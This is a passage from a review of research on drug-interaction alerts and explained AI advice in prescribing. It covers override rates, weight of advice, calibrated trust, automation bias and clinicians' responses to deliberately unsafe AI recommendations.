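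The interviews help explain when extra information might matter. Physicians mostly overrode alerts about familiar drugs, often without further thought. "Everything interacts with warfarin," one said. Another had seen so many warnings of rhabdomyolysis, and so few cases, that the physician no longer found the warnings credible.

Personal experience is a poor guide to a rare harm. If an interaction raised the risk of myopathy on 40 mg of simvastatin tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.8%, a doctor who treated 100 patients taking both drugs would still have about a 45% chance of never seeing a case. If that doctor doubted the alert, naming CYP3A4 in it would not resolve the doubt, but figures from a much larger group of patients might.

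Participants paid more attention to alerts about unfamiliar drugs. One physician who rarely used itraconazole said the alert had influenced the decision and prompted a search for the side effects of azole antifungals. Explaining the mechanism seems more likely to help in a case like this than with warfarin. Many participants said more information would help, but they rarely looked at the extra information already on the alert or behind a link. If developers put the mechanism behind a link, few doctors are likely to open it while placing an order.

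Physicians also described responses that counting overrides would not measure. Some continued the order but planned more blood tests or watched for muscle damage. One changed the prescription because of a QT warning.

These alerts used fictitious hospital figures and fictitious endorsing experts. To give real figures, a hospital would need to know how many of its patients a particular combination had harmed, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that attributing harm to two specific drugs is difficult. The hospital would usually have no such figures for a pair that only an interaction model has flagged.

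### Changing the whole design

Russ and colleagues measured whether prescribers made the right decision, which is more informative than whether they obeyed the alert. They recruited 20 prescribers (14 physicians, four clinical pharmacists and two nurse practitioners) from primary care clinics run by Veterans Affairs, the US health service for military veterans. Each worked through the same three cases once with the original alerts and once with redesigned ones, at least two weeks apart. Half saw the original alerts first.

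The cases could trigger 19 alerts: 11 about drug interactions, five about allergies and three about poor kidney function. A pharmacist and a physician decided in advance which responses were correct. Ignoring a valid alert or acting on an inappropriate one counted as an error. Each prescriber could make up to 11 errors per session.

The redesigned alerts reduced the median number of errors per prescriber from four to two (p = 0.024) among the 18 prescribers who received every alert. In the case that the researchers timed, the median time spent on alerts also fell, from 85 to 56 seconds.

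But the redesign changed many things at once. It put the warnings in a table, grouped similar information in the same column, named the drug being ordered at the top and showed each alert only once. It also added clinical details, such as the patient's symptoms during an earlier allergic reaction. The researchers write that they did not separate the effects of these changes, so the study can't show what a mechanism or any other single component contributed.

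Part of the gain may have come from making every alert visible rather than from better wording. In the original design, prescribers had to scroll to see longer lists of warnings, and six of the 20 missed a total of 19 alerts that were out of view. Two of these were appropriate warnings about critical interactions. The missed pairs included simvastatin with amiodarone. The redesigned box expanded to fit its text, so prescribers could see all the alerts without scrolling.

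Changing the layout of alerts does not always help. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a 2016 randomised crossover trial by Wipfli and colleagues in which moving alerts away from the order form did not significantly change what physicians prescribed.

The prescribers in the Veterans Affairs study were poor judges of their own improvement. Their median number of errors halved with the redesigned alerts, and they were more satisfied with the alerts overall, but they did not rate the alerts as significantly more useful or their own performance as significantly better. A hospital that relied on these ratings could have missed the main benefit. The trust-cue survey calls for caution for the same reason, because it has only ratings and stated intentions.

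Counting clicks would also have been misleading. With the redesigned alerts, two prescribers said they wanted to continue an order but pressed "Cancel" by mistake, which a log would have recorded as accepting the alert. With the original alerts, 12 prescribers said they wanted to cancel a drug but didn't press the second button to confirm. The researchers did not count these omissions as prescribing errors because the live system would have shown an error message.

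Showing the same information again did little to improve prescribers' actions. Most of the original alerts appeared twice, and on the second appearance four prescribers changed to a correct action and three to an incorrect one.

### Showing the risk and the alternatives

DDInteract is a tool that a clinician and patient use together when an anticoagulant interacts with another medicine, such as a painkiller or an antidepressant. It imports the patient's risk factors for bleeding in the stomach or gut from the medical record. The clinician then selects among possible treatments, and the screen shows the cost and estimated bleeding risk of each.

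The tool shows the risk of bleeding as 100 figures. Red figures represent patients expected to bleed, peach figures represent bleeds avoided compared with ibuprofen, and grey figures represent everyone else. To use invented numbers, if ibuprofen caused bleeding in six patients out of 100 and another painkiller in two, the display for the second drug would have two red figures, four peach and 94 grey. The tool therefore presents a choice between drugs instead of the single warning that an ordinary alert gives.

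DDInteract combines the patient's data into an estimate for each treatment. This gives doctors much of what they ask for in interviews, including the likelihood of harm and the alternatives. It also avoids a problem with Duke's alerts, which displayed a potassium level and left the doctor to work out what it meant for the order.

In *Barriers and facilitators to implementing a shared decision-making tool*, Becker, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 clinicians and patients at three US medical centres before the tool entered routine care. The interviewees liked the clear pictures of bleeding risk, the access to the evidence and the ease of use. They worried about short appointments, how the tool would fit into existing work, which staff would be allowed to use it, and patients who were less comfortable with technology. Some thought it could save time in certain visits and complicate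 others.

The interviews took place before the roll-out, so they contain no data on prescribing or bleeding. If a later trial compared DDInteract with ordinary alerts and found fewer bleeds, the cause could be the risk estimate, the list of alternatives or the conversation with the patient. Stating a mechanism, such as "both drugs increase bleeding", would be a minor part of the difference between the two.

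### Nanyang's 2.8 million prescriptions

In September 2026, Indian news reports described a much larger study by Xiaodan Shao, Vivek Choudhary and Arnab Majumdar of Nanyang Business School in Singapore. It covered about 1,700 doctors and 2.8 million prescriptions. According to the Hindi-language report *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई* in Amar Ujala, doctors made 8.6% fewer errors with the help of an AI system.

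The system compared each new drug with the patient's current medicines and warned the doctor while the prescription was still open. Ordinary rule-based software does this too. The reports call the system AI but do not state whether it contained an interaction model. They also do not describe the wording of the warnings, so readers cannot tell whether doctors saw a mechanism, a severity grade or only the names of the two drugs.

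Even the main result is unclear. The first report describes the 8.6% as a reduction in errors, so doctors who would have made 1,000 errors without the system make 914 with it. A second report, Amar Ujala's *डिजिटल साथी*, describes it as the share of potential errors that doctors identified and corrected. That would be 86 of every 1,000, and doctors or a pharmacist might have caught some of those anyway. The first report also says that doctors corrected all 2.8 million prescriptions, which can't be right if that was the total number in the study.

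Neither report explains how the researchers separated the system's effect from other changes. They might have compared doctors before and after getting the system, or doctors with and without it. These designs can give different answers because doctors who adopt new software early may already be more careful. Without those details, the study is at most a sign that interaction warnings can reduce errors. It is not evidence that explaining the warnings reduces errors.

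Two of the reported findings are still relevant to explanations. The benefit was largest for doctors with many patients, who have the least time to read. Doctors also seemed to learn from the alerts. At first they changed prescriptions after seeing one, and later they avoided the risky combinations before any alert appeared.

This learning could be simple memory. A doctor who has seen three warnings about simvastatin with itraconazole may remember the pair without knowing why it is dangerous. Researchers could test for broader learning by checking whether the doctor also avoids simvastatin with clarithromycin, despite never having had an alert about that pair. If so, the doctor might have learned about CYP3A4 itself. An explanation that taught this would be valuable, but acceptance rates would not detect the effect, because the doctor would no longer trigger the alert.

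### Showing fewer alerts

A hospital could also keep the wording and remove the alerts that rarely matter, but the early evidence for this was discouraging. Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014), in *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, found that physicians overrode 95.1% of interaction alerts despite intensive efforts to improve a commercial system and make it interrupt less. Physicians saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day, and those who saw more did not override a significantly larger share. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to the overrides.

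That conclusion goes a little too far. When almost all doctors already override almost every alert, busier doctors can't override many more. Doctors who got used to dismissing alerts when there were more of them may also keep doing so after the number falls. The findings do make it unlikely that modestly reducing the number of alerts is enough if most of the remaining ones are still irrelevant.

A trial in Dutch intensive care units had a better result. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues published it in *The Lancet* in 2024 as *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care on the administration of high-risk drug combinations*. Alerts appeared only for interactions that the researchers considered high-risk in intensive care, where staff already monitor patients closely. The trial analysed 9,887 patients in nine units, which switched to these alerts one at a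 time, in random order, so that each provided data from before and after the change.

Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it. Some of that drop came from differences between units and patients. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated a 12% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 18%. This rate is a closer measure of patient safety than an override rate because it counts drugs that patients received, but it still does not measure harm.

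Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. The other four went from no alerts to a short list of important ones. The 12% therefore combines the effect of removing irrelevant alerts with the effect of introducing relevant ones.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* combined surveys with an analysis of trends before and after a cut in non-critical alerts. The cut improved efficiency and did not affect prescriptions. If prescriptions stay the same after an alert is removed, the alert was probably not influencing them, and a longer explanation would not have been worth adding.

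Patient data can also help a hospital decide which alerts to remove. A rule of the kind Chou and colleagues developed could suppress a potassium alert for a patient whose recent potassium results are normal and keep it for one whose level is already high.

No study here compared explaining more with alerting less in the same hospital, and the trials differ too much in setting and outcome to compare their numbers directly. Still, the Dutch trial found fewer dangerous combinations, while Duke's trial found that adding information had no benefit for high-risk patients. A hospital with many irrelevant alerts therefore has better reason to remove them before adding explanations. It would then have fewer mechanism statements to write and check, and doctors might be more willing to read them.

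### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies gave prescribers the same AI interaction alert with and without an explanation of the mechanism. The alerts in the potassium trial, the trust-cue study and the Veterans Affairs simulation did not come from interaction models. These studies therefore do not test whether explaining the mechanism improves prescribers' decisions about a model's prediction.

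A simple comparison would show two groups of doctors an alert about simvastatin with itraconazole. Both alerts would give the same severity, harm, patient data and advice to suspend the statin, but only one would include a sentence explaining the role of CYP3A4. That sentence might make no difference, since both groups would already have been told what to do.

Explaining the mechanism would be more likely to help if the patient had to stay on a statin throughout the antifungal course and the alert did not name a substitute. The experiment would then need to record which statin each doctor chose, because a count of cancelled itraconazole orders would not show any difference in that choice.

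## Do explanations make prescribers follow AI advice?

Researchers have compared AI advice with and without an explanation for several other treatment decisions, such as how much blood to order before surgery, what dose to give in intensive care and whether to refer a patient for suspected cancer. Most of these experiments measure how much the advice changed the clinician's decision, but few show whether it improved the decision.

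### Measuring how far advice moves someone

The usual measure is the weight of advice. A clinician gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, an AI system recommends 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The surgeon has moved 3 units towards advice that was 4 units away, so the weight is 0.75. Staying at 2 units would give a weight of 0, and moving to 6 would give a weight of 1.

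People usually give advice less weight than their own opinion. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) traces the measure of this weight to an experiment in which people estimated how many cattle in Britain had an infection. They moved only 0.2 to 0.3 of the way towards other people's estimates. Halfway is a natural benchmark, because the average of two equally good opinions tends to be more accurate than either one alone. An AI system deserves more than half the weight if it is better than the doctor, and less if it is worse. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an average weight of 0.44 to an algorithm's advice and 0.31 to another clinician's.

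A high weight can accompany a worse decision. If the surgeon's patient needed 3 units, moving from 2 to 5 changed the order from one unit too few to two too many. The measure also exaggerates small disagreements. When the advice is 6, adding one unit scores 1 if the first answer was 5, but 0.25 if it was 2. The weight is undefined if the first answer already matches the advice.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, had to drop two participants for that reason. The remaining 28 health workers, only five of them doctors, estimated a patient's chance of an imminent heart attack before and after seeing a model's prediction. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and lower without one. At a weight of 0.31, a nurse who first put the risk at 40% would raise it to about 59%. But the researchers had chosen only patients for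 whom the model correctly predicted a heart attack, so its advice was always 100%, and anything that made participants follow it more closely would have looked like an improvement.

### Explaining advice about blood orders

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports the clearest gain from an explanation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. For each invented patient, they made a decision, saw the AI advice and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP scores, or a result with SHAP scores and a clinical interpretation. The researchers used each form for six patients and varied the order of the forms.

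| Measure | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The published averages imply 11 faculty members (the most senior doctors), nine fellows and 43 residents. Weighting the groups by size gives the trust scores in the table and overall weights of advice of about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three forms. The surgeon who started at 2 units and received advice of 6 would therefore end up ordering roughly 4, 4.4 or 4.8 units.

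The weight placed on the advice rose most among faculty, from 0.34 to 0.73. The difference between the forms was not significant for fellows (p = 0.135), but there were only nine of them, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Fellows were also following the advice fairly closely before they saw any explanation. Among participants from surgical departments, the weights differed little between the forms (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58; p = 0.67).

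The abstract reports acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not whether any of the advice was wrong. A higher weight of advice could therefore mean that the clinical interpretation helped clinicians follow correct advice, or that it also persuaded some to follow wrong advice and order too much or too little blood.

It is also unclear what caused the gain, because the third form added a clinical interpretation to everything in the second. In a hypothetical case, a SHAP chart might give a patient's haemoglobin a score of +1.2, and the interpretation might add that the patient is already anaemic and faces an operation with heavy blood loss. That addition gives new information, puts a number into familiar words and makes the screen look better justified, and any of these could have caused the gain.

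Testing them separately would take at least two more forms: the clinical text without the SHAP chart, and a text of the same length that gives no useful reason. The second is needed because the mere presence of an explanation may reassure people. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment outside medicine in which an explanation made people follow the advice more, but a good explanation had no more effect than a poor one.

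On one usability question, participants rated all three forms of the system equally free of unnecessary complexity, which is encouraging for anyone worried about wordy alerts. However, they were reading one case at a time in an experiment rather than trying to get through a ward round.

### Explaining doses in intensive care

Nagendran and colleagues' own experiment had a less encouraging result. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a computer exercise. Each doctor treated 16 patients, the first four for practice, by setting hourly doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

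For the other 12 patients, the doctors saw one of four things: the patient's data alone, the data with the range of doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the data with an AI system's suggested doses, or the data with those suggested doses and an explanation. The researchers compared each dose with what other doctors chose for the same patient without advice, because no one gave a first answer.

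| Information added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI suggestion changed prescriptions significantly for both drugs, and adding an explanation did not change them further. Seeing other doctors' doses did not change prescriptions significantly. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each case in every condition, so those who received an explanation either read it quickly or ignored it.

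The system, called AI Clinician, had sorted patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and worked out a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible. The list showed why the software had put the patient in that group, but not why anyone in the group should receive that dose. An interaction alert would have the same weakness if its explanation were that a pair of drugs resembles other pairs that interact, without the reason those pairs interact.

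The result is therefore good evidence against adding a short list of features to a dose suggestion, but much weaker evidence against explaining the medical reason for the dose. It also can't show whether the advice improved treatment, because doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis and the experiment had no correct answer to compare with.

### Explaining cancer risk to GPs

A group at Imperial College London has studied how GPs use QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 UK GPs read 20 descriptions of patients with possible bowel cancer. They saw the algorithm's estimate but were not told which algorithm it was.

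Pálfi and colleagues analysed the risk estimates from this experiment and found that GPs gave the algorithm and their own judgement about equal weight. The algorithm's influence held up fairly well even when the two estimates were far apart. Its effect on referrals was much smaller. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that the GPs' inclination to refer changed 26% of the time, but their decision switched only 3% of the time. The decisions did move closer to national guidance, which recommends referral once the risk reaches 3%.

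Half of the GPs had also received a description of the algorithm's development and accuracy. These GPs viewed the algorithm more favourably, but the description had no discernible effect on their decisions.

In a follow-up, *Risk prediction algorithms and clinical judgment* (2024), the group explained each prediction with a chart showing how much each symptom or risk factor contributed. According to *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024), this improved neither trust nor uptake. The researchers suspected that GPs had found the chart hard to understand.

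Rago and colleagues then tested how well 69 medical students and 94 members of the public understood such explanations. They compared SHAP with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which changes one feature to a normal value and reports how far the predicted risk falls. One invented patient was a 65-year-old woman who smoked and had indigestion and difficulty swallowing. Her predicted risk of stomach or gullet cancer was 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to her difficulty swallowing and 28.7 to her age.

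Those two numbers add up to more than the total risk. Each is correct, because removing either factor would make the risk low, but a reader who treats them as shares of the total will be confused. This problem is extreme for drug interactions. Removing either simvastatin or itraconazole removes the whole interaction, so Occlusion-1 would attribute all of the added risk to each drug, while SHAP would split it evenly. Neither method shows which drug inhibits the enzyme and which one builds up.

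Most of the medical students could pick out the most important feature in an explanation. But when choosing the correct definition of a SHAP score from four options, they did about as well as chance. They had rated their own understanding of the SHAP charts at 6.2 out of 10.

Both groups felt they understood the Occlusion-1 text better than the SHAP chart. But students trusted only the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more than the SHAP chart. The study had no written version of SHAP, so it can't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the method. Still, the results suggest that the clinical interpretation in the blood study may have worked partly because clinicians didn't have to interpret the scores themselves.

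### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful is much easier than measuring how it affects their decisions. In the intensive-care experiment, doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and each doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

In the blood study, trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated with acceptance, which seems to contradict this. But among its surgical participants, the average trust score rose from 25.1 with the result alone to 30.9 with the full explanation, while their weight of advice hardly changed. The increase in trust was significant and about as large as everyone else's. People who like a system may accept more of its advice in general, but a change that makes them like it more won't necessarily change what they order.

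Many evaluations of explanations still only collect ratings. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* had five clinicians from one hospital score its SHAP explanations. The average scores were between 3.6 and 4.6, and the researchers rightly warn against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit.

Clinicians may also like an explanation because it matches what they already believe. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts, and many said the charts fit their clinical experience. One was pleased to see the blood marker they would have guessed. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. These reactions show only that the specialists found the charts plausible.

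Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians' preferences directly in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* Ten Italian clinicians each reviewed the cases of ten real Covid-19 patients, along with a model's predictions of whether each patient needed hospital care. They saw three explanations for each prediction: SHAP scores, a decision tree readable as if-then rules, and a diagram of probabilities called a Bayesian network.

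Clinicians preferred SHAP overall, but specialties differed. Infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two clinicians who thought aloud while working each spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on a tree.

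The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had deliberately made half of them wrong. The clinicians must therefore have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. The explanations may not have caused this, because the study had no group without explanations and did not ask clinicians for their own answer before they saw the prediction. But a developer who looked only at the preference results would have concluded that SHAP was working well.

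### Trust that matches the model's reliability

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system more where it is reliable and less where it isn't. Raising trust in all of the system's advice does not calibrate it. The table shows how many of 100 decisions prescribers get right in an invented example where they see 100 alerts. Without an explanation, they accept 60% of the correct alerts and 30% of the wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation raises both figures, to 80% and 50%. A calibrating explanation raises acceptance of correct alerts to 80% and lowers acceptance of wrong ones to 20%.

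| Explanation | 90 of 100 alerts correct | 50 of 100 correct | 30 of 100 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 65 | 67 |
| Persuasive | 77 | 65 | 59 |
| Calibrating | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If explanations only persuade prescribers to accept more alerts, right or wrong, they improve decisions a great deal when the alerts are nearly always correct, do nothing when half are correct, and cause harm when most are wrong. An interaction model could be nearly always correct about familiar drugs but mostly wrong about new ones, so the same wording could help prescribers with familiar drugs and mislead them about new ones. The experiments in which explanations raised the weight of advice don't show whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong or just accepted more of it, because they don't report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice.

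Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, did include both. A summary by King's College London lists the conditions: no explanation or one of four kinds, each with correct and incorrect recommendations. For an interaction alert, the four kinds might look like this:

- **Local:** the facts about these two drugs that contributed most to the warning.
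- **Global:** the facts that the model generally relies on for any pair.
- **Example-based:** a similar pair with a known interaction, such as clarithromycin with simvastatin.
- **Counterfactual:** a change that would have prevented the warning, such as replacing simvastatin with pravastatin.

Participants found two of the four kinds of explanation easier to understand than the others. But Naiseh and colleagues conclude that explanations in general can lead people to rely too much on AI recommendations, so being easy to understand was not enough to prevent this.

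Counterfactual explanations look promising for interactions because they could name a substitute drug, which is what many prescribers want. *Explainable recommendation*, a research protocol from the same project, notes that a counterfactual can be useless in medicine, such as when it suggests changing the patient's age. If an interaction model wrongly scores a substitute as safe, the counterfactual will recommend it.

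In the protocol, practitioners checked with an AI system whether they could approve a patient's prescription, a task close to an interaction alert. They thought aloud through ten such decisions so that the researchers could see where trust went wrong. According to *Explainable recommendation*, designers often assumed that people would engage with an explanation and use it to decide. Earlier evidence suggested that explanations did not improve calibration and even introduced new errors.

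### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference between the studies is the type of explanation. The strongest result came from a clinical interpretation, while lists or charts of features had no effect on intensive-care doctors or GPs. This is a reason to prefer clinical wording, but fluent text is not enough. Digital Health Insights reports a diagnosis study in which AI predictions improved clinicians' accuracy by 25.8% when shown alone and by 17.7% when shown with an explanation written by a language model. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation may not have reduced accuracy, but it clearly didn't produce a large gain.

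How the researchers measured influence may also matter. In the blood study, clinicians had to commit to an answer and then reconsider it, which draws attention to whatever they see in between. Nagendran and colleagues compared different doctors, whose doses already varied widely, so they could have missed a small effect of the explanation. But their averages show no sign of one, since the fluid dose shifted slightly less with the explanation than without it.

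Even without an explanation, some participants may also have been following the advice nearly as much as they were willing to. In the blood study, the three groups started between 0.34 and 0.61 and all finished between 0.73 and 0.77, possibly because most clinicians would go no further than about three-quarters. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that their doctors may have reached a similar limit with the AI suggestion alone. If so, an explanation would most affect people who are sceptical of the advice alone, as the faculty members were.

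The findings on expertise are harder to reconcile. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which explanations improved non-specialist doctors' accuracy in reading chest X-rays. In the blood study, the most senior doctors responded most. Seniority isn't the same as expertise in the task, and senior physicians may order blood less often than residents do, although this is a guess.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. Bergomi and colleagues studied ten clinicians, whose individual rates of agreement with the predictions they saw ranged from 70% to 100%. A hospital that tests an explanation on ten volunteers could get quite different results depending on who volunteers.

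### From a dose to a yes or no

When an interaction alert appears, the doctor usually has to either continue with the order or cancel it. The order is the doctor's first answer, and the alert is always advice against it. If continuing counts as 0 and cancelling as 1, each doctor's weight of advice can only be 0 or 1, and the average is the acceptance rate.

This makes it harder for an explanation to have a visible effect. Suppose a doctor thinks a combination has a 1% chance of serious harm, the alert puts it at 9%, and the doctor would cancel the order at 6%. With the three approximate weights from the blood study, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the doctor's estimate would rise to 5%, 5.8% or 6.6%, and only the last would lead the doctor to cancel. A doctor who would cancel at 4% would do so even without an explanation, and one who would cancel only at 8% would continue even at the highest weight.

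The GP study shows the same gap in practice, as GPs often changed their inclination to refer but rarely changed their decision. *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Palfi and colleagues, 2025) notes earlier research suggesting that a physician's inclination to refer is fairly stable. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues) found that a model's predictions made clinicians 20.9% more accurate about how long patients with advanced cancer would live, but hardly changed their recommendations for palliative care.

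Ordinary interaction alerts also interrupt prescribers, whereas participants in these experiments expected advice on each case and had agreed to consider it. A doctor on a ward has already decided what to order and may dismiss the alert out of habit without reading it, so a similar text in an ordinary alert would probably produce a smaller gain than in the blood study.

The choice between kinds of explanation does seem to carry over to drug-interaction alerts. "Itraconazole blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin" is closer to the clinical interpretation in the blood study than to a list of scores, and nothing in these experiments suggests that prescribers would benefit from also seeing the scores.

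## Do explanations help prescribers reject wrong advice?

One safety argument for explaining AI advice is that doctors who can see the reasons behind a recommendation should be able to recognize poor advice by its poor reasons. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues break this argument into steps in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). A doctor receives an unsafe recommendation with an explanation, notices a flaw in the explanation or finds nothing in it that would justify such unusual advice, and so rejects the recommendation.

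An explanation may not help a prescriber reject wrong advice. The prescriber may not read it, may miss the flaw, or may notice the flaw and follow the advice anyway. An explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. The best test is therefore to compare how prescribers respond to the same wrong advice with and without an explanation, but few studies do this.

### False alerts in ordinary prescribing software

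Prescribers can rely too much on alerts even when no AI is involved. Automation bias means relying on a system so much that one misses the problems it misses or accepts its errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested for this bias in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and every patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. Three cases had correct alerts, three had no alerts, and three had wrong alerts, where the software warned about a safe drug but not about the unsafe one.

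| Error | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Student left out the safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The study's abstract reports that wrong support increased missed errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the type of case, and gives a range of 51.7% to 65.8% for errors caused by false alerts. Both ranges are easy to misread because they are differences in percentage points from the cases without alerts. In the simplest cases, for example, 83 of 120 students (69.2%) followed a false alert and left out the safe drug, compared with four of 120 who left it out when there were no alerts. The abstract reports the difference, 65.8 points.

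Some of the drugs were unsafe because of an interaction. Students missed an interaction 28 times without alerts, seven times with correct alerts and 60 times with wrong ones. Interrupting the students or giving them longer cases made no detectable difference to automation bias.

These alerts gave reasons. Each began with a general warning and then gave details, and students could open a drug reference from the alert. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check. Some did, and one overrode a false alert because the reference listed no interaction. Lyell and colleagues cite research from other fields in which people who checked less made more errors of this kind, although some made them even after looking at all the information they needed. Training people about automation bias, prompting them to check and letting them experience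 failures have done little to prevent such errors.

The students may have missed more unsafe drugs partly because of the false alert itself. Every case contained exactly one real error, so a student who removed the safe drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the missing warning.

Experienced prescribers may also behave differently from these students, who overrode correct alerts in only 8.3% of cases. In practice, experienced prescribers override about 90% of interaction alerts. Where doctors dismiss alerts by habit, fewer would follow a false one. But if a hospital removes irrelevant alerts, doctors may start to trust the rest, and may also take the absence of an alert as a sign that a prescription is safe. Lyell and colleagues warn that more accurate automation tends to increase automation bias, so the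 hospital would need to watch more closely for missed interactions.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care ward

Festor and colleagues tested how doctors respond to dangerous dosing advice from AI. In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were deliberately extreme, such as suddenly stopping a vasopressor that was maintaining the patient's blood pressure.

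According to the abstract, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations and 29% rejected safe ones, but these figures measure different things. The 29% counts only cases in which physicians said they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The 92% also counts cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which is a reasonable response to a dangerous recommendation. When only the stopped doses are counted, the figures are 83% of unsafe cases and 29% of safe ones.

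The physicians could clearly notice bad advice. This doesn't show that the explanations helped them, because no group received recommendations without explanations.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the physicians, provide some evidence about what they used. Nagendran and colleagues describe the four explanations on the screen:

- how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
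- how it expected the dose to change the patient's risk of death
- the five patient measurements that influenced it most
- the three past cases that had most influenced its training

The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their eyes rested on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. That difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase. The physicians also didn't look more at the patient's chart or monitor when the advice was unsafe.

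A more basic limit of the experiment is that, for any given patient, the explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they contained no special clue that the dose was dangerous. The study can show whether physicians turned to the explanations when something looked wrong, but not whether a visibly poor explanation would have helped them. The physicians still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each kind of explanation did not match how much they looked at it.

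They probably recognised the danger from the dose itself, since intensive care physicians know what a normal vasopressor dose is. A doctor who sees a false interaction alert for two unfamiliar drugs has no such knowledge to check it against.

Asking for help may be a more reliable defence. Physicians wanted a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after seeing an unsafe recommendation. For an interaction alert, the equivalent would be a call to a pharmacist. But colleagues can also mislead. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse tried to persuade each physician to change their mind about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians gave in and accepted it.

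In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues studied a tool for choosing antidepressants, a task closer to the decision a prescriber makes after an interaction alert. According to Nagendran and colleagues, explanations did not stop clinicians from following recommendations that the researchers had deliberately made poor. This is more direct evidence against the safety argument than the eye-tracking results. But the choice of an antidepressant depends heavily on the patient's history, so a doctor may find it harder to spot a flaw in such a recommendation than in a claim about a single enzyme.

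### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

The most favourable result comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4: a brief answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

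Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. The researchers' figures on how often radiologists followed the model don't support their conclusion that the reasoning helped physicians spot the model's errors. The ranges in the table reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

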